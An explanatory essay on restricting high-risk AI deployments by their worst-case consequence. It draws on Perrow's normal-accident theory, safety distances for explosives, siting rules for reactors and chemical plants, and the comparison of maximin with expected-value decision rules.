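# Restricting High-Risk AI Deployments by Their Worst-Case Consequence

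## What it means to restrict AI by worst-case consequence

Restricting AI by worst-case consequence means deciding who may use an AI system, and for what, based on how much harm its worst failure or misuse could do, however unlikely. Some older safety rules already work this way. For example, planners keep houses away from certain chemical plants because of how bad a leak could be. Most AI regulation so far gives more weight to likelihood.

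Two AI deployments can have the same expected death toll but very different worst cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hospital chain uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, and its errors kill ten patients a year, one at a time and in different towns. An electricity company uses another AI system to run the controls of a regional power grid. Almost every year nothing goes wrong, but each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a long winter blackout that kills 10,000 people. Multiplying deaths by probability gives ten expected deaths a year for both systems.

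A regulator who multiplies the probability of an accident by the number of deaths it would cause treats the grid controller and the dosing system alike. A rule restricting every deployment that could kill 1,000 people at once covers the grid controller but leaves the dosing system to ordinary medical law, even though the dosing system kills people every year and the grid controller will probably not kill anyone in its builders' lifetimes.

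Suppose the engineers improve the grid controller until the chance of the blackout is one in a million each year. Expected deaths fall to one per century, so the first regulator has less reason to restrict the system. The second regulator would still restrict it, because 10,000 people could still die. The company can escape that restriction only by making the worst outcome less severe, for instance by giving the system control of one district instead of the whole region.

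### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something able to cause harm, considered apart from how likely the harm is | An AI system with authority over the grid's switches |
| Consequence | The harm that follows if things go wrong | A winter blackout with 10,000 deaths |
| Probability | How likely that harm is over a stated period | One in a thousand per year |
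| Risk | The severity of a harm combined with its probability | Ten expected deaths a year |
| Deployment | Putting an AI system to use, whether inside its developer, for chosen customers, for the public or by publishing its weights (the model's parameters) | The company's use of the controller |

A consequence-based rule restricts an AI deployment if its worst possible outcome is severe enough, however likely that outcome is, whereas a risk-based rule depends on both severity and probability.

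In law, the label "risk-based" is looser than that. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, found no agreed set of practices behind it. Regulators apply it to almost any scheme that sorts activities by some assessment of risk and concentrates effort on the worst class. Fry's main example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a list of practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as critical infrastructure and light transparency duties on a further class, and leaves the rest alone. The Act assigns systems to these classes without multiplying deaths by probability. Providers of high-risk systems must then estimate how likely harm is under intended use and foreseeable misuse.

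Fry also argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Being unable to calculate probability is a reason to leave it out of the test, but a regulator who cannot estimate impact cannot apply a consequence-based rule either.

What triggers a rule is separate from what the rule requires. Severity can trigger a ban, a restriction or a duty. A ban on AI grid control would forbid any company to use it. A restriction would limit who may use the system, for what and where, for example by allowing only licensed operators to use it, confining it to one district or letting it only advise human controllers. A duty would let a company use the system on condition that it tests the system, keeps a manual crew on shift or reports faults.

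The AI Act contains all three forms of restriction, but it applies them according to the kind of use, not the number of possible deaths. According to Fry's summary, it bans social scoring, limits police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing persons, and requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service. Someone who opposes using a deployment's worst case to justify a ban may still accept using it to justify a duty.

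### Perrow's argument from normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the organisational sociologist Charles Perrow made a well-known case for judging technologies by their catastrophic potential. He started from the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he set out to write one.

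Ohio University's *Book Review*, a long set of course notes on the book, describes the accident. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have alerted the operator to the closed valves. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. The light for that valve showed only that the control system had ordered it to close. All this took thirteen seconds. Coolant then drained through the open valve for 140 minutes.

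Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in hidden or unexpected ways, and operators have to infer what is going on from indirect signs. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, and a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

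In a system of that last kind, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine in a way no designer foresaw. He called the result a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built, even if it almost never happens. Trying harder does not remove the possibility, since every added safeguard is one more part that can fail or interact with the others. Managers also face a dilemma, because tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for operators on the spot who are free to improvise.

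If nobody can list the ways a system might fail, a calculated failure rate deserves little trust. The Ohio University notes illustrate this with the Space Shuttle. Managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on a mission at around one in 100,000, while engineers closer to the hardware put it at one in 100 or 200. Perrow instead charted technologies by their net catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives, and drew lines dividing them into three groups.

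| Perrow's verdict | Position on the chart | Technologies he put there |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less catastrophic potential, costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

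He used "catastrophic potential" to mean that a single accident could kill hundreds of people, or disable or shorten the lives of far more, even millions. He did not cover harms that are spread out and happen by design, such as pollution from burning fossil fuels.

Perrow's chart is not strictly a consequence-based rule. Its horizontal axis combines how prone a system is to accidents with how bad they would be, and its vertical axis measures the cost of doing without the system rather than harm. In December 1984, the year the book came out, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's later figures. After that, a rule based only on severity could hardly keep chemical plants in the mildest group. Perrow's chart might still keep them there, because an industrial society would find it very expensive to do without them.

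### How far the theory reaches

Safety engineers have disputed the claim that accidents in such systems are unavoidable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call Perrow's conclusion "overly pessimistic". They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and protective devices. They accept that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core.

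But engineers have other ways to make a system safer, many of which also make it simpler. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or decouple the parts, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft apart. They can also limit the damage from an accident without knowing its cause. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship could sink. The ability to limit damage in this way is a reason to prefer a rule that rewards smaller worst cases over abandoning a technology.

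The theory also gives no timeframe for "eventually." *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues, who point out that inevitability hardly matters in practice if the wait is far longer than the system's working life. The theory gives a reason to believe that an unforeseen path to disaster exists, but it doesn't give a rate, so it doesn't help compare the risk of the grid controller with that of the dosing system.

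Perrow's account is more careful than the popular version of his theory. In his encyclopedia entry, he says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. He also explains that catastrophes are so rare because a leak must coincide with the right wind, a nearby population, no warning and a poor emergency response. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential at American plants over 20 years, but the other conditions never coincided.

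A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the worst case is small. This part of the argument holds even if Dulac and colleagues are right about inevitability, because the gas killed the same number of people whether a system accident or plain negligence released it.

### Applying the theory to AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so operators may not recognise a near miss and so lose the chance to learn from it. Such systems act too fast for a human supervisor to step in when they trade shares, defend networks or fight. Competition increases the risk because keeping up with a faster rival is a reason to skip tests.

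Maas makes exceptions that are useful for drafting rules. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, but its output passes through slow human institutions before it takes effect, which leaves time to catch errors. In health care or transport, everyone involved also has an interest in safe operation. Maas expects the acute danger where there is neither time to catch errors nor a shared interest in safety, above all on physical and virtual battlefields.

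He therefore recommends that regulators and developers look for ways to loosen the coupling or reduce the opacity of AI systems, and to limit a system's autonomy or speed when it runs outside the environment its makers intended. He also wants developers to share incident reports and avoid all relying on the same architecture, and he suggests that the precautionary principle could support many of these measures. He warns against trusting in a human "in the loop", who may approve bad requests out of habit and then take the blame.

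Maas does not propose a consequence-only ban. He names no severity threshold and calls his suggestions "largely speculative". A limit on autonomy is a restriction in the sense defined above, but it applies because of how a system is built and where it runs.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, keep Perrow's two properties and add two more. The first is availability. Few people can obtain a reactor, but anyone with ordinary hardware can run many AI models, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world. The second is incompleteness. Developers release AI systems that are accurate only to a certain level and often fail on unfamiliar inputs. They say that whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked 80% of the time depends on what happens the rest of the time, and therefore on the consequences of failure.

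They judged in January 2023 that AI was not yet tightly coupled, since few systems passed the output of one model to another. That judgment dated quickly, because developers now run many AI agents together. They suggest adding a confirmation screen to a self-driving car connected to a language model, so that a person approves each operation, but Maas's warning about habitual approval applies to such screens.

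Bianchi and colleagues reduce Perrow's scheme to two groups, technologies to abandon and technologies to redesign, and say that abandoning AI "is not an option". This omits Perrow's middle group, technologies to restrict. Their conclusion also treats AI as a single technology, whereas Perrow singled out *some* marine transport. A regulator who judges each deployment separately can refuse the grid controller without restricting the rest of AI. Estimating the cost of alternatives is then manageable, because the regulator need only consider what it would cost to run this grid with human controllers, or with a weaker system that only advises them.

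### The decisions a rule-maker faces

Neither paper provides a rule that an official could apply. To write one, a rule-maker has to make five decisions, each of which narrows the options for the next.

1. **Whether consequence alone should decide.** Probability, benefits and the cost of alternatives could all count as well. Defenders of severity alone appeal to precaution or to maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
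2. **Where to put the severity threshold.** The threshold is the amount of harm at which the rule applies. Perrow thought in hundreds of deaths, and the grid example used 1,000. A lower figure brings in far more deployments.
3. **What counts as the worst case.** The worst conceivable case is anything not physically or logically impossible. The worst credible case leaves out what assessors think too remote, which lets a judgement of likelihood back in. Assessors also need to know which safeguards they may assume will work. Even the dosing system is uncertain on this point: a faulty update that reached every hospital on the same day might kill thousands.
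4. **What can do the work of distance.** A planner can move houses away from a chemical plant. An AI model that anyone can download has no surrounding zone to keep clear.
5. **Which legal form to use.** The choice runs from a ban through a licence to a duty. It also depends on whether anyone can still enforce the rule after a developer has published a model's weights.

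## How rules for hazardous sites use the worst case

Officials who decide what may stand near an ammunition store, a nuclear reactor or a tank of chlorine have already faced these decisions. Most of their rules follow the same procedure:

1. Name an accident, such as the explosion of everything in the store.
2. Calculate how far the harm reaches, meaning the distance at which blast, radiation or gas falls to a chosen level.
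3. Restrict what may stand inside that distance, usually by keeping out homes, schools and hospitals.

Following these steps doesn't require estimating how often the accident happens. In practice, though, likelihood nearly always influences which accident the officials name in step 1.

### Explosives

The procedure is simplest for explosives that can detonate all together. Assessors assume that the whole store goes off at once, and then use a formula for the distance:

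D = K × ∛W

D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K is a factor that depends on what needs protecting and how well. Because of the cube root, eight times as much explosive needs only twice the distance.

The current American military standard is the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025). For an ordinary above-ground store and the nearest inhabited building, K starts at 40. If the store holds 27,000 pounds of explosives, the cube root is 30 and the formula gives 1,200 feet. The standard requires 1,250 feet, because fragments and debris from a store this small reach further than the dangerous blast. At 64,000 pounds, the blast sets the distance. The cube root is 40, so the nearest inhabited building must be 1,600 feet away.

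| Explosive in the store | Distance to inhabited buildings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 451 to 30,000 lb | 1,250 ft unless a structural analysis supports less | 27,000 lb: 1,250 ft |
| 30,000 to 100,000 lb | 40 × ∛W | 64,000 lb: 1,600 ft |
| 100,000 to 250,000 lb | A formula that raises K gradually from 40 to 50 | 200,000 lb: 2,770 ft |
| Over 250,000 lb | 50 × ∛W | 500,000 lb: 3,969 ft |

An operator can shorten the required distance by making the explosion smaller or by containing it. If the operator splits the 64,000 pounds into two equal stacks and builds barriers that stop one from setting off the other, only one stack counts toward the distance, which falls to about 1,270 feet. A store of 100,000 pounds needs 1,857 feet for an ordinary building, but only 1,250 feet behind the rear wall of an earth-covered magazine.

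A site cannot shorten the required distance by promising to handle the explosives more carefully, because the formula does not include staff quality or years without an accident.

The standard still accounts for probability. The required distance for a public road is only 60% of that for a house, because people spend less time on a road than at home. If an operator cannot meet the distances, the standard allows "risk-based siting" under separate conditions.

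### Reactors and the accident "not normally considered credible"

American reactor siting began with a formula. In 1950 the Reactor Safeguard Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in report WASH-3, proposed an exclusion radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. A 10,000-kilowatt reactor would need a radius of one mile. A large modern plant, at about three million kilowatts, would need 17 miles, or more than 900 square miles without residents. The formula did not allow a smaller radius for a reactor with a containment building, the sealed shell that engineers later put around power reactors.

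Few sites near a city's electricity customers could pass such a test. In 1960 the commission's chairman, John McCone, asked his expert advisers for criteria to judge proposed sites. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), replied on 22 October with four ideas that it already used:

- Everyone outside the site should have a reasonably good chance of avoiding serious injury in an unlikely but credible accident.
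- A credible accident should not expose so many people to radiation that it significantly shortens average lives, damages genes or raises the rate of leukaemia.
- Society should gain something from having the plant there instead of in a more isolated place.
- Even in the most serious accident possible, one "not normally considered credible", the number of deaths should not be catastrophic.

The limit on deaths in the worst possible accident is a consequence-based rule in the strict sense, although the committee gave no number for "catastrophic".

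Others had suggested accepting as much damage from reactor accidents as from accidents in other industries. The committee rejected this as premature because it knew too little about the probability of reactor accidents to use such a comparison, and because nuclear power did not yet meet an economic need that could justify ordinary industrial risks. Although it did not trust anyone's estimate of the probability, the committee said it did use "the fact that the probability of a serious accident is very low".

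To judge an actual site, the committee compared the owner's analysis with what it called a generalised accident. It assumed that all the noble gases in the reactor core, half the halogens (mainly iodine) and 1% of the less volatile material escaped into the containment building. It then assumed that this mixture leaked out at the rate the building was designed and tested to meet, in weather that would disperse it poorly. The committee called its reasoning about the size of the release "admittedly loose". It also assumed that the containment building would hold, though it was "more confident, but not certain" about the engineering behind this.

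The results determined three rings around the reactor. Nobody would live in the innermost ring. The next would have few enough residents that they could leave before receiving 25 rem, a dose too low to cause immediate illness. Cities of more than 10,000 to 20,000 people had to be further out. Part of the test for these cities was that no resident should receive more than 200 rem even if the containment failed completely. Seven weeks later, a follow-up letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (1960), gave 300 rem, a dose that can kill, as its example limit for that case. The change suggests there was little evidence for any particular figure.

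In both letters, the figures applied only to types of reactor that engineers already knew how to run. According to both, a new design should be built at an isolated site, and the less anyone knew about how it would behave, the more isolated the site should be.

The committee asked the government to keep its numbers out of the regulations, because they would give "a false sense of positiveness" and discourage better ones. The commission wrote numbers into a regulation anyway, in April 1962. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, an applicant works through these steps:

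1. Assume a release of radioactive material from the core. A footnote explains that this should be at least as bad as the release from any credible accident, and that applicants have generally assumed a substantial meltdown.
2. Apply the leak rate that the containment can be shown to achieve, and the weather at the site.
3. Draw an exclusion area large enough that a person standing on its boundary for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
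4. Draw a low population zone large enough that a person on its outer boundary would stay within the same doses for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
5. Check that the nearest population centre is at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of that zone. A very large city may need to be further.

The applicant does not estimate how often cores melt. But the calculation does not cover a containment that breaks open, which was the case the committee had in mind when it wrote about catastrophic deaths. Only the extra distance from towns and cities leaves a margin for that case.

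Crediting the containment allowed much smaller exclusion areas. At later American plants they often extended less than a mile from the reactor, compared with 17 miles under the 1950 formula. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, three cores melted, the containments leaked far beyond their design rates, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres, or about 12 miles. The 1950 formula gives about 15 miles for each of the two larger reactors. An evacuation zone differs from a permanent exclusion area, and no member of the public died of acute radiation sickness, but the 1950 formula was a better guide than the later exclusion areas to how far the government would have to act once the containments failed.

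### Farmer's objection

In 1967 the British nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer attacked the idea of a credible accident in *Siting Criteria*, a paper he gave at a conference in Vienna. He saw no logical way to divide accidents into credible and incredible ones. An "incredible" accident may be just several ordinary failures on the same day, which is close to the point Charles Perrow would make about normal accidents in the 1980s. An assessor who divides accidents this way will design carefully against the ones judged credible and ignore the rest.

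Farmer proposed plotting every possible accident on a chart, with the amount of radioactive iodine it would release on one axis and how often it would happen on the other. He drew a sloping line across the chart. Accidents below the line were rare enough for their size, and designers had to make any accident above it smaller or rarer.

The slope of the line reflects how much a regulator dislikes large accidents. With a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, one release of 10,000 curies counts the same as ten releases of 1,000 curies, because the expected harm is the same. Farmer used a steeper slope of −1.5, so an accident ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. His method combined severity and probability without treating equal expected harm as equally acceptable. It could restrict the grid controller in the earlier example strictly while still giving its builders a reason to make a blackout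 less likely.

This answers the complaint that the word "credible" hides a judgement about probability, but not the Advisory Committee's complaint of 1960, because somebody still has to supply the frequencies. There may be records for a pipe that breaks once in a thousand years of operation, but for a rare combination of failures the assessor has to multiply estimates together and hope the failures are independent.

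### What the US reactor rules now require

American law has moved some way towards Farmer's approach. The 1962 procedure still covers reactors whose owners applied before 10 January 1997. For later applications, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation Factors for Stationary Power Reactor Site Applications* (1996) keeps the exclusion area, the low population zone and the one-and-a-third margin. It also requires that the risk from accidents be low for both individuals and society as a whole. Reactors should be away from "very densely populated centers", and the government generally prefers areas of low population density. However, safety, environmental or economic factors can justify a site with more people nearby.

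The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors, affirmed a newer route, Part 53 of the same code, on 25 March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that probabilistic risk assessment is central to this route, whereas it mostly supplements other analyses under the older ones. Applicants may choose their route.

The *Siting Requirements* in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations keep the 25-rem limits at the two boundaries. But developers no longer have to keep the fixed distance from a population centre, which depends only on where people live. They can still use that distance, or the NRC can approve the site after comparing the risks to society, explicitly including their probability, with the benefits.

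The NRC wants to extend that choice to its older rules. In July 2026 it published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Reactors whose accidents would have smaller consequences could follow simpler siting criteria, and any developer could request a more populated site based on a risk-benefit comparison. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

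### Planning land around chemical plants in Europe

European countries have combined severity and probability in many ways to decide how far homes should be from hazardous plants. The European Union's Seveso II Directive, named after a 1976 chemical accident in Italy, required member states to maintain appropriate distances between homes and plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The Seveso III Directive of 2012 kept that duty, but neither directive prescribes how to calculate the distances.

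Christou, Gyenes and Struckl (2011), in *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe*, sorted the national methods into four groups.

| Approach | How planners set the distance | Where likelihood comes in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A fixed distance for each type of substance | In deciding what counts as state-of-the-art safety | Germany |
| Consequence-based | The reach of the worst credible accident | In deciding which accidents are credible | France before 2003 |
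| Risk-based | Wherever a person's yearly risk, or the risk of many deaths, exceeds a limit | In the calculation itself | Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| Semi-quantitative | A combination of categories, some numerical and some not | Often as a range, such as one in 100,000 to one in a million per year | Italy, France since 2003 |

German planners aim, if possible, for a plant that poses no risk beyond its fence. The operator must use state-of-the-art technology and take further measures to keep the effects of an accident on the site. Planners arrange the surrounding land in steps, so that an industrial area borders farmland or a mixed district instead of housing. Fixed distances are based on typical accidents, and nobody calculates a probability for the individual plant.

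Before 2003, French planners drew two zones around a hazardous plant. The inner zone extended as far as the worst credible accident would kill people, and planners allowed no urban development there. The outer zone extended as far as that accident would cause irreversible injury, and planners kept out sensitive groups and prevented any increase in population density. They reasoned that measures good enough for the worst accident would also protect people from smaller ones. Within each zone, the same restrictions applied regardless of distance from the plant.

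The Dutch limit for homes is a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at the plant kills someone who is always at that spot. Dutch planners also consider how many people a single accident could kill. Their guide value is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million per year for one that kills a hundred. The guide value therefore falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, which is a steeper slope than Farmer's. British planners use three zones, with boundaries where a resident's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose is ten, one and 0.3 in a million.

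These methods can give very different answers for the same plant. In 2006, a group led by Valerio Cozzani, which included Christou, compared several of the criteria on a single case. Christou and colleagues cite that work as part of the evidence that planning decisions diverged between countries. An example with invented numbers shows how different the answers can be.

A hypothetical plant has one large tank of toxic gas and a pipe leading from it. The tank bursts once in a million years and kills people up to 1,500 metres away. The pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and kills people up to 200 metres away. The wind blows towards any particular house a tenth of the time, and everyone downwind within range dies.

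Under the old French method, a planner treats the burst tank as the worst credible accident and allows no homes within 1,500 metres, an area of about seven square kilometres. The Dutch limit for individuals applies instead to each resident's yearly risk. A house 1,000 metres away is exposed only to the burst tank, so a resident's yearly risk is one in ten million, which is within the limit. At 150 metres, a house is also exposed to the pipe, and the yearly risk of about one in 100,000 is over the limit. The planner therefore keeps homes out of a circle with a radius of 200 metres, an area 56 times smaller than under the French method.

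### Why France changed its method

On 21 September 2001, an explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse devastated the surrounding districts. Christou and colleagues count 30 deaths and about 2,000 injuries. Two years later, a new French law required operators to consider the probability of accidents and how quickly they develop, as well as their severity.

The country gave probability more weight after the catastrophe partly because the old method had not covered this accident. Planners had based the zones around the factory on releases of toxic gas. The explosion came from a store of substandard ammonium nitrate, and the factory's safety studies had not examined a detonation there, so the worst-case rule gave the neighbours no protection from it.

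A wider search for scenarios is the more useful remedy for that problem. Adding probabilities would not have solved it, because assessors do not assign a probability to an accident they leave out. After Toulouse, French and European officials held a conference in Lille, which recommended that countries use common scenarios and, as far as possible, common data. The European Commission's researchers then began building a shared database to help planners select scenarios.

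The new law also covered people who already lived beside dangerous plants. It let the authorities expropriate the most exposed homes and gave some other owners a right to sell. Banning new houses in a large circle around a plant costs the government little cash, but buying all the existing ones can be ruinously expensive. Officials who must buy the houses on each additional street therefore have a strong reason to ask how likely the accident is.

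French planners place accidents in broad classes of probability instead of adopting the full Dutch calculation. They can relax the restrictions if an operator shows that the plant's layout or additional safety equipment has made a particular accident less frequent. French officials call their method probabilistic for that reason, and Christou and colleagues consider the description fair.

### The US chemical rule

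The United States uses a harsher worst case for chemical plants but attaches milder regulatory consequences to it. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1996 Risk Management Program rule applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. For a toxic gas, the operator must assume that the largest vessel or pipe releases its whole contents in ten minutes, so a tank with 20,000 pounds of chlorine would release 2,000 pounds a minute. The operator normally also assumes a light wind and very stable air, which keep the cloud concentrated, and then calculates how far the gas travels before it thins to a specified level.

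When estimating the worst case, the operator may count only passive protective equipment, which works without people, machinery or a power supply. This includes a wall around the tank or an enclosed building, if it would survive the accident. Automatic shut-off valves and water sprays are excluded because they might fail when needed. The operator may also count a firm limit on how much the staff put in the tank, since that reduces what can escape.

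The result helps to decide which duties the operator has. It does not decide whether the plant may stay where it is, or whether anyone may build a house next to it. The operator can qualify for the lightest level of regulation if the gas would reach no homes, schools or other public places, the site has had no accident with serious effects outside its boundary in the past five years, and the operator has made arrangements with the local emergency services. Otherwise the operator has to run a fuller accident prevention programme, and the rule sets further duties to prepare for emergencies.

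Operators at those other sites must also analyse at least one more likely accident for each toxic substance they hold, and this analysis may count shut-off valves and sprays. Emergency planners therefore get both a worst case and a more realistic one. The agency could be strict about the worst case because an exaggerated distance leads to paperwork, training and inspections. If the same distance required demolishing a neighbourhood, operators and residents would dispute every assumption behind it.

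### How the word "credible" brings probability back

Most of these rules leave probability out of the formula but still depend on it, because someone has to decide which accidents to consider. Christou and colleagues found that every European method took likelihood into account in some way. Planners using the deterministic and consequence-based methods did so when they chose their scenarios. They classed an accident as inconceivable and dropped it if they had reason to think it was extremely infrequent.

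Suppose the planner using the French method for the invented chemical plant decides that the burst tank is too unlikely to be credible. The worst credible accident is then the broken pipe, and the radius drops from 1,500 metres to 200 metres, the same as under the Dutch limit. The planner has used the probability of a burst tank without having to publish or defend it.

Christou and colleagues write that planning for extremely unlikely events "could completely block any development in the vicinity of the plants", so excluding those events is "of paramount importance" if planners are to reach workable decisions. But they also say that planners do this unsystematically. Two planners assessing the same plant can disagree about whether an accident involving the tank is credible, and neither has to state the threshold they used.

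The explosives standard does not fully avoid this. It assumes that everything in the store explodes, but a person outside the required distance can still die. The Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board describes K as depending on "the risk assumed or permitted". The 1,250-foot distance for fragments is where at most one hazardous fragment lands on every 600 square feet, and some fragments fly further. Planners must also ignore how far a rocket could travel if its motor ignited, because no practical separation could allow for that.

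The American chemical rule comes closer than the others to ignoring likelihood, but it does not cover the worst conceivable case. It covers only a release from the largest single vessel, and an earthquake that broke every tank on the site would release more gas.

Officials who draft a rule therefore have little chance of keeping probability out altogether, but they can make the judgement visible. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would define which events a reactor's basic design must withstand and which lie beyond it, and draft guidance would set thresholds for sorting events between the two. People could then argue about the published thresholds. The American chemical rule instead specifies the accident in law. Operators must model the ten-minute release even if they think it absurd, so assessors have much less room to shrink the worst case by calling it not credible.

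### Rewarding safety without trusting the numbers

Critics object that consequence-based rules give operators too little credit for making a plant safer. Suppose the operator of the invented plant fits the pipe with equipment that makes a deadly release twenty times rarer. Under the Dutch limit, the risk at 150 metres falls from about ten in a million per year to 0.6 in a million, and the restricted area disappears. Under the French method, with the burst tank as the named accident, the circle remains at 1,500 metres, so the operator's spending on safety frees no land for the town.

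Christou and colleagues argue, in favour of methods that count probability, that operators have a reason to invest in safety measures beyond the usual standard if planners relax restrictions in return. They note, however, that some countries with risk-based rules do not accept failure frequencies below the generic values in reference handbooks, so even there an operator may get no credit for better equipment.

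The criticism is also too broad, because a consequence-based rule still rewards making the accident smaller, as in the grid example. The invented plant's operator could replace the large tank with several small ones, or enclose it in a building strong enough to survive the burst. Owners of explosives stores similarly benefit from adding barriers and soil, and reactor owners from a containment that leaks less. But if nobody can make the accident smaller at a reasonable cost, a rule that ignores prevention gives the operator no way to reduce the restricted area.

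Defenders of the consequence-based method reply that rewarding prevention is only as reliable as the estimates of how often accidents happen. Their method avoids disputes over those estimates because it doesn't need a figure for accidents that have rarely or never happened. In the invented example, suppose the tank bursts once in 50,000 years instead of once in a million, twenty times as often as the assessor believed. A resident 1,000 metres away then faces a yearly risk of two in a million, which is over the Dutch limit, and the correct circle has a radius of 1,500 metres. Several generations could live inside that circle before a burst tank revealed the mistake.

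An error of that size is quite possible. The managers' and engineers' estimates for the Space Shuttle, mentioned earlier, differed by a factor of at least 500.

France and Italy try to compromise by using broad classes of probability. Christou and colleagues point out that an assessor can defend a range of one in 100,000 to one in a million per year much more easily than an exact value of 3.64 in a million. The range is also easier to explain to the public. Broad classes work for equipment with a long record, where informed people might differ by a factor of two or three and still choose the same class. But the estimates of the Shuttle's managers and engineers would have been nearly three classes apart, even with each class spanning a factor of ten.

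## Deciding whether consequence alone should settle the matter

When informed people's estimates of a disaster's probability differ a hundredfold or more, multiplying severity by probability can justify either allowing or barring the same activity, depending on whose estimate is used. An official can avoid this dispute by considering only the worst outcome. Few decision theorists defend that as a general rule. They disagree about whether it is right in special circumstances and how often those circumstances arise.

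### Maximin beside expected value

Call each option open to an official *a*, such as deploying an AI system or barring it. Call each way the future might go *s*, with probability *p(s)*, and call the value of the result *u(a, s)*. The two rules are then:

Expected value: choose the *a* with the highest Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Maximin: choose the *a* with the highest min u(a, s), taken over every *s*

Under expected value, the official averages each option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the best average. Under maximin, the official picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The official can apply maximin without knowing the probabilities or how much worse one result is than another, as long as the results can be ranked.

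In a hypothetical case, an AI system would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion loss. It would break even if the probability of that loss were 1 in 1,000, because the expected loss would also be $10 billion. In this example, credible estimates of the probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Expected value of deploying | Verdict by expected value | Verdict by maximin |
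|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | +$9.9 billion | Deploy | Bar |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 0 | Either | Bar |
| 1 in 50 | $200 billion | −$190 billion | Bar | Bar |

Under maximin, the official compares the worst result of each choice. Barring the system leaves society where it was, while deploying it could leave society $9.99 trillion worse off. The official therefore bars the system whichever estimate is right.

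An official who judges a deployment only by its worst result would bar it even if the benefit were $5 trillion, because the worst result would still be a large net loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that scores either 7 or 6 with one that scores either 15 or 5. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, favours the first because 6 is better than 5. It gives up a possible 8 points to protect a single point. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), describes a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, although the loss would be negligible for a country.

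A related rule, minimax regret, does count forgone benefits. The official works out the most that society could later regret each option and picks the one with the smallest maximum. In the invented example, the greatest regret is $10 billion for barring the system and $9.99 trillion for deploying it, so the official again bars it. But minimax regret favours deploying a system that would bring $12 trillion if it worked and cost $10 trillion if it failed, while maximin does not.

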